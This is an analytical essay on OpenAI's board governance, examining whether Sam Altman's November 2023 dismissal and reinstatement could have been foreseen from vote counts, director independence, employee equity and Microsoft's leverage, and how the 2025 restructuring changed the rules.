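The four directors who dismissed Altman would still have won if one of the three departed directors had stayed and opposed them, because four is a majority of seven. Two more opponents would have stopped them, because a board of eight needs five votes. But Loeber argued that the dismissal would have been less likely with even one of the three still there, perhaps because that director might have talked a colleague out of it or warned Altman.

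Loeber also wrote that board changes were never the biggest news about OpenAI, and so did not cause the concern they perhaps should have. Bloomberg had counted the departures in July, but there is no sign that anyone published how many votes it would take to fire the chief executive before the board did so.

### Was the board "majority independent"?

Altman told the Senate in his written testimony that "the board remains majority independent" and that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Under the usual test for a charity, independent directors also cannot work for the organisation. By that test, he was right that most of the board was independent, both at the hearing on 16 May and on 22 June, the submission date on OpenAI's copy. Four of the seven directors, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Hurd, were not employees.

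Three weeks later the claim was no longer true by the usual test, because three of the six directors were executives. OpenAI had made the same claim on its "Our structure" page, which was still online on 29 July, after Hurd had left. Unless OpenAI edited the page after that, visitors that autumn still read that most of the directors were independent.

The claim could still be true if independence meant only having no equity. Altman held none directly and had only a tiny indirect interest through Y Combinator, so counting him would make four of the six directors independent. But he testified that independent directors have no equity, which does not mean that every director without equity is independent. A chief executive with no shares still depends on the company for his job and standing.

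OpenAI had a reason to judge directors' independence by equity, since a director without shares has less incentive to side with investors against the mission. But that test doesn't help decide who can judge the chief executive. Under it, Altman would have been one of the four independent directors, and the other three could not dismiss him without an executive's vote.

In its tax returns OpenAI had to report how many of its directors were independent, and its figures are hard to reconcile:

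| Return for | Voting directors | Counted as independent | Directors not employed by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 2020 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 2022 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

For 2019, OpenAI reported one more independent director than it had outside directors, so it either treated an employee as independent or made a mistake. For 2020, it reported one fewer than it had outside directors. The form doesn't ask for names, but the director OpenAI left out may have been Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the business. Only the 2022 figure matches the number of outside directors, and that return was not yet public when the board dismissed Altman.

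The 2020 figure was available, though, and it fits poorly with Altman's testimony. He told the senators that the board "remains" majority independent, which suggested that it always had been, but OpenAI had reported that only half of its directors were independent at the end of 2020. A journalist could have compared the two documents and asked him about the discrepancy.

Even if the investment by Hoffman's foundation counted as his, OpenAI could keep to its 2019 rule that only a minority of directors could hold stakes. Altman, one of three employees on the eight-person board, had no direct equity, so at most three directors had stakes. If he had held one too, the number could have reached four, which is not a minority.

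Some directors also had ties to a competing product or to one another. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chat service that used OpenAI's technology and partly competed with it. Loeber thought this conflict was more direct than the one Hoffman had resigned over, and that D'Angelo should have left when he started work on Poe. Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British-founded research organisation. Loeber considered it inappropriate for two of six directors to be so closely associated, because it made their votes predictable.

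Loeber may have been too severe, since two people can belong to the same advisory board and disagree about a chief executive. But if Toner and McCauley did tend to vote together, a dismissal was more likely than if all four directors decided independently. Suppose a dismissal needs all four votes and each director is equally likely to vote for or against. The chance of success is one in sixteen if they decide independently, but one in eight if two of them always vote the same way. This is one of the few features of the board that made a dismissal more likely, and Loeber raised it only after the dismissal.

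### A chief executive among his judges

Altman sat on the board that could dismiss him. Many chief executives sit on their own boards, and Fortune had mentioned his seat in June without treating it as a problem. But his vote carried more weight on a board of six, where four votes were needed to pass anything, than it would have on a large board. Brockman, the chairman, was also an executive. The 2016 bylaws did not bar Altman from voting on his own removal, although a separate conflict-of-interest policy might have.

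Altman's seat on the board mainly suggested a risk of deadlock. The bylaws required the board to elect its officers every year, so the directors could regularly choose someone else without formally firing anybody. But an officer stayed in post until the board elected a successor, so a three-three split would have kept Altman in his job.

It also gave the other directors a reason to act without warning. Altman was entitled to notice of any meeting, and the bylaws provided for the president to preside. OpenAI's return for 2022 lists him as director, president and chief executive, which earlier filings had left unclear. Calling a meeting in the ordinary way would have given him two days to win over one of the four people the other directors needed. An outsider with a copy of the bylaws could have worked this out, but apparently nobody wrote about it.

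### Part-time directors and empty seats

The outside directors had other work. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. In its 2022 return, OpenAI reported that each spent three hours a week on the nonprofit, and that McCauley spent another three on related organisations. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were each listed at five hours for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations. OpenAI reported these rounded averages itself, so they are a poor measure of how hard anyone worked, but they suggest that the three outsiders together gave OpenAI about 12 hours a week, compared with 120 for the three executives.

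Part-time directors are normal, and their other jobs were no secret. Working part-time made it harder for the outside directors to find out what was going on, and so to be confident enough to act, but it didn't suggest that the board would either dismiss the chief executive or deadlock. Zilis and Hurd each received $75,000 from related organisations in 2022, while OpenAI reported no pay for D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner. The outsiders who remained after July 2023 therefore had no director's fee to lose by angering the management, which made it slightly easier for them to act. The public could not have seen the 2022 figures before November 2023.

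An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation quoted a venture capitalist who felt that the board had had little traditional governance since Hoffman left. That was unfair to D'Angelo, who had been chief technology officer of Facebook before he ran Quora. The venture capitalist also made this judgment after the dismissal.

The empty seats were easier to see. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI said it meant to add a director soon, and D'Angelo joined about two months later. Toner joined at about the time Karnofsky left. In 2023, by contrast, the seats of Hoffman and Zilis had been empty for about eight months at the time of the dismissal, and Hurd's for four. The bylaws provide that the members, who were the directors themselves, "may" fill vacancies, but do not require it. The members could also have reduced the size of the board, in which case there was no vacancy to fill.

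The vacancies were the strongest public hint of deadlock. Appointing a director, like dismissing the chief executive, required a majority of those voting, so on an evenly divided board each side could block the other's candidates. A patient search for good candidates would have looked the same from outside, but the longer the seats stayed open, the more likely deadlock was as the explanation. Altman later said that the directors had been unable to agree on additions, but nobody seems to have suggested this publicly at the time.

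### No named successor

Before November 2023, OpenAI had not told the public who would run the company if Altman left. Few companies name a successor in advance, since doing so can unsettle the current chief executive and disappoint others who want the job. The bylaws gave the board the power to fill the post, and the board could have had a private plan. Outsiders could therefore have inferred very little from OpenAI's silence.

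On the day of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) announced that Murati would be interim chief executive and that a search for a permanent successor was under way. Having an interim ready suggests that the directors had done some planning, but they had no permanent replacement. They would have to recruit one with three board seats still empty, at a company whose staff had just lost Altman. The lack of a permanent replacement had no bearing on whether four directors would vote to dismiss him.

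## Was it visible that staff and Microsoft could undo a dismissal?

If four directors voted to dismiss Altman, OpenAI would still need its engineers to come to work the following week and Microsoft to keep supplying computers. By the autumn of 2023, anyone who followed the business news could have known that OpenAI's employees hoped to sell stakes at a very high price, and that the company relied on Microsoft for money and computing. These facts came out at different times, mostly in finance and technology articles, and a reader had to put them together to see what they meant for the board.

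### What employees owned

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit units. The Information, reporting on a sale of these units in early 2023, described them as essentially rights to OpenAI's future profits. The press usually called them shares, but they gave employees no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. Their returns were capped, as investors' were, and the board could reinvest profits indefinitely. An employee could therefore get cash for a unit only if the board distributed profits or someone bought the unit.

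Startup employees often wait to sell their shares until their company goes public or a larger one buys it. Business Insider noted in its account of the share sale that Altman had said he expected neither. OpenAI's employees therefore relied on tender offers, in which outside investors buy employees' stakes at a set price. OpenAI completed one around April 2023, which valued the company at about $27 billion. It had started the process the previous autumn, so an employee who missed one sale could not count on another soon. The Information put the staff at 400 and described rising demand for their skills, which suggests that many of them could have found work elsewhere.

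Some important details about the units came out later or remain unclear. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a later thread on the EA Forum, reports that many employees received more of their pay in units than in salary, and could sell the units only at tender offers that OpenAI hosted. A forum thread is weak evidence, but the claim fits what The Information had reported. The size of the cap on employees' units is harder to establish. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an undated note that traces the caps through several years of statements and press reports, acknowledges that its writer did not understand how employee equity worked.

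### The share sale of autumn 2023

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly exploring share sale on an up to $90B valuation* (2023) summarised a Wall Street Journal report of 26 September that OpenAI wanted to sell a few hundred million dollars' worth of existing stakes in a new sale, at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. The proceeds would go to employees, not to the company. In October The Information reported that the investment firm Thrive Capital, which had also bought employees' stakes in the spring, was leading the purchase. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023) put the valuation at $86 billion on 19 October and reported that OpenAI had not finalised how it would allocate the stakes and that the terms could still change.

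If an engineer's units were worth $1 million at the April price, they would be worth about $3.2 million at a valuation of $86 billion, provided the cap did not limit their value and OpenAI had not issued many new units. The gain would be unrealized until the sale closed. If the board dismissed the chief executive before then, the buyers could ask for a lower price or withdraw, and the engineer could not sell the units on a stock market instead.

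The price was also unusually sensitive to bad news. The Information calculated that the new valuation was more than 60 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, so buyers were paying almost entirely for future growth. It is less clear how easily OpenAI could have replaced Thrive. In September, SiliconANGLE reported intense interest, including from the Japanese investor SoftBank. But in October, McKay (2023), in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Tender Offer*, reported that other investors were shying away from the valuation. These reports could both be true, since investors may have wanted a stake in OpenAI but not at that price.

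At $300 million, the planned sale would have covered only about a third of one percent of the company's $86 billion valuation, though it would still have averaged $300,000 each for a staff of 1,000. *OpenAI governance by force*, a later piece by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimated that an engineer with two years at OpenAI had about $8 million in units to sell at the $86 billion price. At that figure, 38 such engineers could have filled a $300 million sale. Either Sacra's estimate is too high, or the sale had grown, or most employees could have sold only a fraction of what they held. In the last case, they would have had a reason to protect the company's value long after the sale closed.

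But a reason to avoid disruption wasn't necessarily a reason to defend Altman. If employees believed that a new chief executive could steady the company in a few days, they stood to make more money by keeping quiet and letting the sale go through. A mass resignation would have endangered the sale more than the dismissal itself. Threatening to resign made financial sense only if employees expected the board to give in, or if another employer would make up what they lost. An observer in October could see that the staff had a lot of money at stake, but couldn't predict from that alone what they would do.

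Neither Tan and colleagues nor SiliconANGLE connected the sale with the board's power over Altman. That is weak evidence that nobody had thought of it, because news reports about a share price rarely discuss how a company might dismiss its chief executive. Journalists made the connection as soon as he was dismissed. Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, wrote that the sale had been in its final stages and might have closed as soon as the following month. Reuters dates their report to Saturday, the day after the dismissal. OpenAI completed the sale at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), but only in February 2024, when Altman was back in his job.

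### Microsoft's money, computers and licence

OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion, on 22 July 2019, four months after it set up the capped-profit partnership. Altman told the Senate in written testimony that Microsoft invested again in 2021 and in January 2023. The testimony did not give the amounts, but SiliconANGLE reported $10 billion for January 2023, and Robison gave a total of $13 billion in June 2023. If both figures are right, Microsoft invested about $2 billion in 2021.

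OpenAI disclosed its reliance on Microsoft's computers from the start. In the 2019 announcement, Brockman wrote that Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and that they would jointly develop supercomputers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Fortune (2019) pointed out two days later that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as payment for cloud computing. OpenAI therefore relied on Microsoft both for its computers and for much of the money to pay for them, and would have to replace both at once if the two companies fell out. Altman described the 2023 investment to the senators as providing "necessary capital and advanced supercomputing infrastructure".

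The licence seems to have become more generous. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license some of its technology short of AGI, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. On that account, the nonprofit's board could still have withheld a model from Microsoft. In 2023 B&T described Microsoft's licence as exclusive and quoted Musk's claim that Microsoft had rights to all the software and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and can't run without. Altman confirmed part of this in his written testimony, which said that OpenAI did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside OpenAI and Microsoft.

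Musk's wording implies that Microsoft had copies of the models, but does not show what it could do with them. He mentioned only what Microsoft needed to run the models, and a right to run a finished model is worth much less than a right to train its successor.

The table sets out what the public accounts disclosed about employees and Microsoft and what they left open.

| | Public before 17 November 2023 | Left open, or reported later |
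|---|---|---|
| Employees' stakes | Capped rights to future profits | Later: for many, a larger part of their pay than salary |
| Share sale | Talks at $86 billion, led by Thrive | Later: in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman |
| Microsoft's stake | Reported as 49 percent, with no board seat | Later: OpenAI described it as a right to profits |
| Computing | Microsoft the exclusive provider under the 2019 agreement | Whether and how fast OpenAI could move to another supplier |
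| Licence | Technology short of AGI; Microsoft had model weights | Whether Microsoft could build new models from them |

The press paid most attention to the size of Microsoft's stake. According to Business Insider, the Journal reported that Microsoft could not take part in any financing round that would raise its stake above 50 percent. That limit did not affect a dismissal, because no stake in OpenAI carried a vote on the nonprofit's directors. Rose Chan Loui told Wiblin in 2024 that OpenAI's website stopped calling Microsoft a "minority owner" in December 2023 and described it as having only an interest in the profits.

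### How a partner without a vote can press a board

A partner has leverage when it can withstand a breakdown in the relationship better than the other side. Microsoft could make a dismissal more damaging for the board or easier for the staff to resist, even though it could not vote against one.

The most direct way for Microsoft to help undo a dismissal was to offer OpenAI's employees jobs. Their threats to resign would be more believable if they had somewhere to go, and Microsoft could afford to hire hundreds of engineers and compensate them for units that had lost their value. Most large employers that hired OpenAI's staff would have had to start again without OpenAI's models, but Microsoft already had the computers and the weights. If Microsoft's licence let new employees develop the models further, it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI by hiring OpenAI's staff, leaving the board with few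 employees.

Microsoft could also have applied slower pressure through computing, because OpenAI needed more computing power every year. It could have delayed an expansion, or declined to discuss the next investment until it knew who was in charge. Switching off the servers would probably have broken a contract, and Microsoft's own customers would have suffered too. The board could have gone to court over a broken promise, but would have had little remedy if Microsoft honoured the existing contract and offered nothing more.

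Having copies of the models also protected Microsoft from retaliation. If OpenAI had supplied its technology only through its own service, the board could have responded to pressure by threatening to cut Microsoft off. That threat was much weaker if Microsoft could run the existing models itself. The board could have withheld later models if the licence still allowed it, but this would have mattered only once OpenAI had trained some, and it needed Microsoft's computers to do that.

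Microsoft also needed OpenAI. Robison wrote in June 2023 that Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into its whole product line, and SiliconANGLE estimated that Microsoft's January investment was worth about $30 billion on paper at a $90 billion valuation. Microsoft therefore had a strong interest in a quick settlement, but not necessarily in Altman's return. If the directors had consulted Microsoft first and named a successor it trusted, it might have used the same leverage to support them.

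Musk came closest to saying any of this in advance, when he worried that OpenAI's leaders were underestimating Microsoft's control. The remark is undated in B&T, but *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT* (Berger, 2023) quoted it on 17 May, six months before the dismissal. Musk was worried about who would profit from AI, not about a change of chief executive.

### Altman's own position

Altman had no stake to sell and no extra votes. Any practical power he had came from other people's wish to work with him, and by the summer of 2023 there was plenty of public evidence of that. Robison called him the world's unofficial "A.I. kingpin" and described a tour that had taken him from Tel Aviv and Dubai to Washington. In September a photographer caught him leaving a closed-door forum on AI at the US Senate. A famous chief executive can quickly tell the public his side of a dismissal, and many people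 will already be inclined to believe him.

Altman's role in raising money mattered more than his fame, which would not have been enough on its own to reverse a dismissal. OpenAI was going to need a great deal of money. McKay reported in October that Altman had spoken of raising $100 billion to develop AGI, nearly eight times what Microsoft had invested by then. Investors who might provide such sums would want to know who was going to spend them. Altman had also run Y Combinator, which had backed Airbnb, Stripe and DoorDash, so he knew the people who finance startups far better than a successor from the research side would have.

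Altman also had business ties to Microsoft outside OpenAI. Helion, an energy company in which he had invested $375 million, agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity about three months after Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI, according to a later account by Sacra, a vendor. The contract gave him no say over OpenAI's board, but it suggests that his relationship with Microsoft would have continued after a dismissal.

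Still, OpenAI itself had signed the contracts with Microsoft, and they would remain in force under a new chief executive. The researchers, not Altman, had built the models. An observer in October 2023 could reasonably have thought that his departure would hurt OpenAI's next round of fundraising but barely affect its daily work. Journalists that year described his influence to explain how important he had become. Robison, for one, did not ask whether the other directors could manage without him.

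### Is this only visible in hindsight?

Many technology companies pay their staff in equity, depend on a large partner and have a famous chief executive. Many of them replace the chief executive without a revolt, so nobody in 2023 could have inferred from these features that OpenAI was a special case.

Invented figures can illustrate the strength of this objection. Suppose that 5 of every 100 dismissed chief executives get their jobs back within weeks, and that all 5 of their companies have staff equity and a large partner, as do 57 of the other 95. Then 62 companies have both features, and the dismissal fails at 5 of them, or about 8 percent. An observer who noticed the equity and the partner would have been right to raise the estimated risk from 5 percent to 8 percent, but would not have had grounds to predict that the dismissal would fail.

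Adding features that are rarer among the 95 companies raises the estimate. If only 10 of them also had a share sale about to close and a partner with copies of the main product, the risk would be 5 in 15, or a third. But hindsight distorts the estimate most at this step, because someone who knows the outcome can keep adding details until only OpenAI fits the description, which makes the failure look certain. A feature should count only if there was a reason before the event to think it mattered.

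The board's duty to the mission passes that test, and it affected what employees with equity could expect from a dismissal. At an ordinary company, directors answer to shareholders, so employees who own stock can assume that the board dismissed the chief executive to make the company more valuable, even if they disagree with the decision. OpenAI's employees had signed papers warning them that the board might sacrifice their stakes. If it dismissed Altman for the sake of the mission, neither they nor the investors had reason to expect the decision to make them richer. Anyone who read the 2019 announcement could have worked out that a dismissal might set the board against everyone with a financial stake in the company.

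OpenAI's own history was evidence of the opposite, because it had survived Musk's departure in 2018. He told CNBC in 2023 that he had given about $50 million, chosen the name and recruited key scientists, including Sutskever, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. Even if he exaggerated, an observer could have concluded that it could survive losing an important founder. But Musk left voluntarily, and he was not the chief executive. He also left before OpenAI had issued profit units or received Microsoft's money, so the people who stayed had much less to lose.

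It would therefore be unfair to blame anyone for failing to predict in October 2023 that a dismissal would be undone. A fairer question is whether the directors should have prepared for this, since even an 8 percent risk justifies some precautions when the whole company is at stake. They could have sounded out Microsoft or made sure that senior researchers would stay, though anyone they told might have warned Altman. They could also have waited for the share sale to close, but then Thrive would have paid the full price without knowing that the board was about to remove him.

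## What did the dismissal and its reversal show about the earlier claims?

The directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and he lost his job the same day. Altman had therefore been right about the law when he said at the Bloomberg summit in June that the board could fire him. He had also been right to tell the Senate that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The directors did not consult Microsoft before they dismissed him, and Nadella testified that he had known nothing in advance, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella thought a director should have contacted him, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". Five days after the vote, the board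 reinstated Altman.

### From the vote to the reversal

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Altman recalls that he accepted the decision at first, thinking "the board gets to do this", and planned a small research effort. That evening OpenAI's executives told him they were going to fight. On Saturday morning two directors called to ask whether he would talk about coming back, and said they had not meant to destabilise the company. So at least two directors were considering his return within a day of the dismissal, before Microsoft had publicly offered anybody a job.

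By 18 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, already had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff, according to internal documents disclosed at the trial and reported in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial defends partnership with OpenAI*. He testified that he did not want the staff to start their own company or be recruited elsewhere.

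The talks ran through Sunday, when the board appointed Shear as interim chief executive instead of bringing Altman back. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. Microsoft also offered to match the pay of any employee who followed them, according to *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024).

OpenAI's employees sent their letter to the board the same day. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures, from about 96 percent of the staff. Pringle gives more than 700, and Altman later recalled 97 or 98 percent of the company, probably because people kept signing. Besides wanting Altman and Brockman reinstated and the board to resign, the employees asked for two new lead independent directors and proposed Bret Taylor and the former director Will Hurd. They said they might otherwise move to Microsoft,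 which had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". They also called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI".

Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier, headed the list of names. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, was close behind her and publicly regretted his part in it. His change of mind did not legally oblige the board to do anything. With Altman and Brockman off the board, four directors remained, and under the 2016 bylaws the three outsiders could have outvoted Sutskever and kept Altman out, though they had no way to stop the staff from leaving.

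Altman also set terms, testifying that he would return only if the old board was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The outgoing directors won concessions in return for their consent. Altman told Fridman that they had suggested Larry Summers and that D'Angelo stayed on, and Fan and Nguyen note that neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat on the first new board. Microsoft had an informal say as well, since jurors saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new directors.

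### Why did the dismissal fail?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about risks to human survival, told Wired soon afterwards that "they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The board did fire Altman, who was out for five days while two other people held his post, so Ord was literally wrong. But Wired quoted him in response to Altman's remark in June, which Altman had made when asked why the public should trust him. On that question Ord's point holds, because a board's power to fire a chief executive is not much protection if he returns after five days and most of the directors lose their seats.

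Aprill and colleagues conclude that Altman was in charge "and not the board". If this also covers the years before the dismissal, it is a larger claim than Ord's, because it implies that the board's approval of earlier decisions, such as the Microsoft deals, was no check on Altman either. His victory in an open contest over five days is weak evidence that he had already been getting his way in the boardroom.

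Aprill and colleagues also thought the employees' letter would have meant more if the signatories had not hoped to profit from OpenAI's valuation. At Davos in January 2024, Altman argued instead that the employees' willingness to resign showed how committed they were, because resigning "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many was most of their wealth. Both points have some force, since carrying out the threat would have been ruinous but employees may have expected the board to give in. The equity was in danger in any case. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, says outside investors were pulling out of purchases of employees' stakes and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero.

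The chapter gives a more general explanation based on "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who have large claims on a company's future profits and whom the company cannot do without. Ordinary shareholders can vote or sue, but they cannot stop the company's work. OpenAI's founders had kept shareholders away from the board, then given equity to engineers and Microsoft, who could stop the work. On this account, Altman's personal following matters less, because staff and Microsoft would have resisted any dismissal that threatened their profits. The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI.

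Others blamed the directors' handling of the dismissal. Nadella called it "amateur city" and testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them about why they did it. On 20 November Evan Epstein, who directs a business law centre in San Francisco, told Fortune (2023) that "bad governance can destroy a company". The employees objected to the process as well as the result, writing that the process had "jeopardized all of this work". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. That was enough time to prepare an explanation and a successor. If bad handling was the main cause, the design is less discredited, because a more experienced board with the same powers might have made the dismissal last.

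However, the handling of the dismissal is hard to separate from the board's design. The directors who wanted Altman out needed every one of their votes, and an ordinary meeting would have warned him. The secrecy that angered the staff was partly needed to get those votes. The Harvard chapter also suggests that a board with no shareholders, far from the daily work, may have misread how employees and Microsoft would react.

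### What evidence would separate these explanations?

Two of the best-informed people did not stand by the dismissal, which is evidence against the view that it failed because the directors did not explain it. Sutskever had written a report for his fellow directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, meaning a last desperate attempt to save it. Murati, by Brockman's account, was the only member of the management team who knew of the dismissal in advance. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, later counted her among the witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to them, misled them or deceived them. Yet she signed the letter and was in touch with Altman while he was out. Fortune (2026) reports that when he asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction,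 she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

Neither case shows whether a full explanation would have prevented the revolt. Murati may have agreed with some of the complaints about Altman without thinking he should be fired. Sutskever's reversal suggests that knowing the reasons was no longer enough once the revolt had started. But he was afraid of what his colleagues would do, and most of them had not heard the reasons. If the directors had published a full explanation on the first day, fewer employees might have threatened to leave, and Sutskever might have had less to fear.

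Employees' messages to one another that weekend would be better evidence, particularly if they showed who organised the letter and when. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup" (Mendocino Voice, 2026). If those calls started the revolt, Aprill and colleagues are probably right to stress Altman's personal power. By Friday evening, however, executives had decided to fight. If Altman had not asked them to, a revolt might have followed the dismissal of any chief executive they liked.

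Money would in principle be the easiest motive to test, by checking whether employees who held a lot of equity signed sooner than those who held little. Comparing those who signed with those who refused would be less useful, since only about 4 percent refused and they may have been unusual in other ways. One could also ask whether as many employees would have signed if they had already sold their units in the share sale, but only as a thought experiment.

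November 2023 may also be a poor test of Altman's implied claim in June that the board could protect the public from dangerous decisions about AI. The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal, and the directors who led the review said it found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Sutskever's report accused Altman of creating an environment that was bad for developing AGI safely, and Aprill and colleagues quote Toner as saying that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. Whichever account is right, the directors did not point employees to a specific dangerous product. Some of the 96 percent might have chosen differently if they had.

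### Altman's second thoughts

Altman reconsidered his June statement twice in the following months. At Davos he treated the dismissal as proof that the statement was right. "The board did have all of the power there," he said, adding that he had not considered returning until directors called him. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president on the panel, said the company had brought him back because of pressure from employees. Altman wanted a board above him, but one that had to answer to somebody, and he called the lack of accountability "a clear issue with what happened".

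Altman went further with Fridman in March. He said that boards usually answer to shareholders but that the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves", and that OpenAI should perhaps have thought about that more. He wanted the board to answer to the world as a whole, as far as that was practical. When Fridman asked whether he trusted himself with the power that AGI would bring, Altman replied that the board had been legally able to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He admitted that this made it harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board could just fire him.

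The complaint that the board had too much formal power, with nobody above it, is different from the complaint that it had too little practical power over Altman. A remedy for the first could make the second worse. If investors or employees had elected the directors, for example, the board would have been more accountable, but the people who wanted Altman back would have been choosing his supervisors.

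Altman found it harder to discuss his own part in the failure. He told Fridman that he had first accepted the decision as "the will of the board" but had later clearly fought it, and that he could defend having done so. A board's power to fire a chief executive matters most when he disagrees with the decision, and he may sincerely believe that it is a mistake and that the company will collapse without him. A board that can fire him only with his cooperation therefore has very little of that power.

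In May 2026 Molo played the jury the clip about governance failure. Under later questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Altman gave a more formal account, saying that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). That is legally accurate, but it does not explain why the directors voted to reverse their original decision.

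### What the directors and Microsoft had expected

The trial also produced testimony about what some of the people involved had thought before 2023. McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, said in a recorded deposition that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure. She had believed it was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but said it depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. OpenAI had also publicly identified investor pressure as a danger, but the pressure that reversed the dismissal came mostly from employees.

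Nadella's testimony suggests that Microsoft had expected to hear about such a decision but had not counted on being able to stop it. He said the company had taken a large risk in investing $10 billion in 2023 and could have lost the money. Microsoft had negotiated for access more than for votes. According to Piedmont Exedra, in addition to its licence it obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. Dismissing the chief executive could be read as such a decision, but Microsoft probably did not read it that way, since Nadella complained of bad manners and not of a breach of contract.

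Both witnesses were recalling in 2026 what they had believed years earlier, and both had something to protect. McCauley had lost her seat after voting to dismiss Altman. Nadella's company was a defendant, and Musk accused it of helping to engineer Altman's return, so it suited Nadella to stress how little he had known. The court did not decide whose account was right. On 18 May 2026 the jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

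### Remedies, and the restructuring of 2025

The Harvard chapter concludes that OpenAI had been "solving for the wrong variable" by guarding against shareholders, and looks for ways to change what employees and suppliers want. A company could give its staff more shares if it met safety targets and fewer if it had accidents. It could also pay them in cash raised from bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. The chapter finds problems with both ideas, because safety targets are easy to manipulate, some dangers appear only years after the shares vest, and few lenders would offer billions on such terms. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. In 2023 such a committee might have helped the directors to learn more and explain themselves better, but it would not have given employees a reason to stay.

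OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with its own board in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had insisted on changes to an earlier plan that would have sidelined the nonprofit. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the earlier plan, compared the old and new structures that November in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. The table combines his account with Schizer's description of the dismissal rule.

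| | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's control of the business | Direct management, through the general partner | Appoints and can remove the for-profit's directors; controls safety and security through a committee |
| Votes needed to dismiss the chief executive | Simple majority of the nonprofit's board | Two-thirds of the for-profit's non-employee directors |
| Investors' power over directors | None | Two-thirds of the other investors can remove a director of the for-profit |
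| Attorneys general | Ordinary authority over charities | The same, plus agreements that require regular meetings and advance notice of some changes |

In 2023 the nonprofit's board could give the business orders on any subject. It can now do so only on safety and security, and otherwise has to work through the for-profit directors it appoints. In principle it could dismiss the chief executive indirectly, by replacing those directors with people who will do it.

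For now, the indirect way adds almost nothing, because the two boards have nearly the same members. Courthouse News reported in May 2026 that the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman, and that all of them except Zico Kolter also sat on the for-profit's board. That makes seven directors on the for-profit's board. If Altman is the only employee among them, dismissing him directly takes four votes, two-thirds of the other six. If the nonprofit's board still decides by simple majority, using the indirect way against Altman's wishes takes five votes. At least four of those five directors would also sit on the for-profit's board, where they could dismiss him directly. The right to appoint directors will matter more if the two boards come to have different members.

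Altman is also chief executive of both organisations. When Molo asked him in court whether he could fire himself if he misbehaved, Altman resisted the question for a while, then said, "I have no present intent of doing so."

In 2023, investors could put practical pressure on the board but had no legal right to remove directors. Their new right would let them remove directors who had voted to dismiss a chief executive, although the nonprofit would appoint the replacements. Luciano-Adams puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent and the nonprofit's at 26 percent. If votes are proportional to stakes and the nonprofit's are excluded, Microsoft has slightly more than a third of the votes (27 of 74 points). It could then block a removal on its own but would need other investors' votes to pass one.

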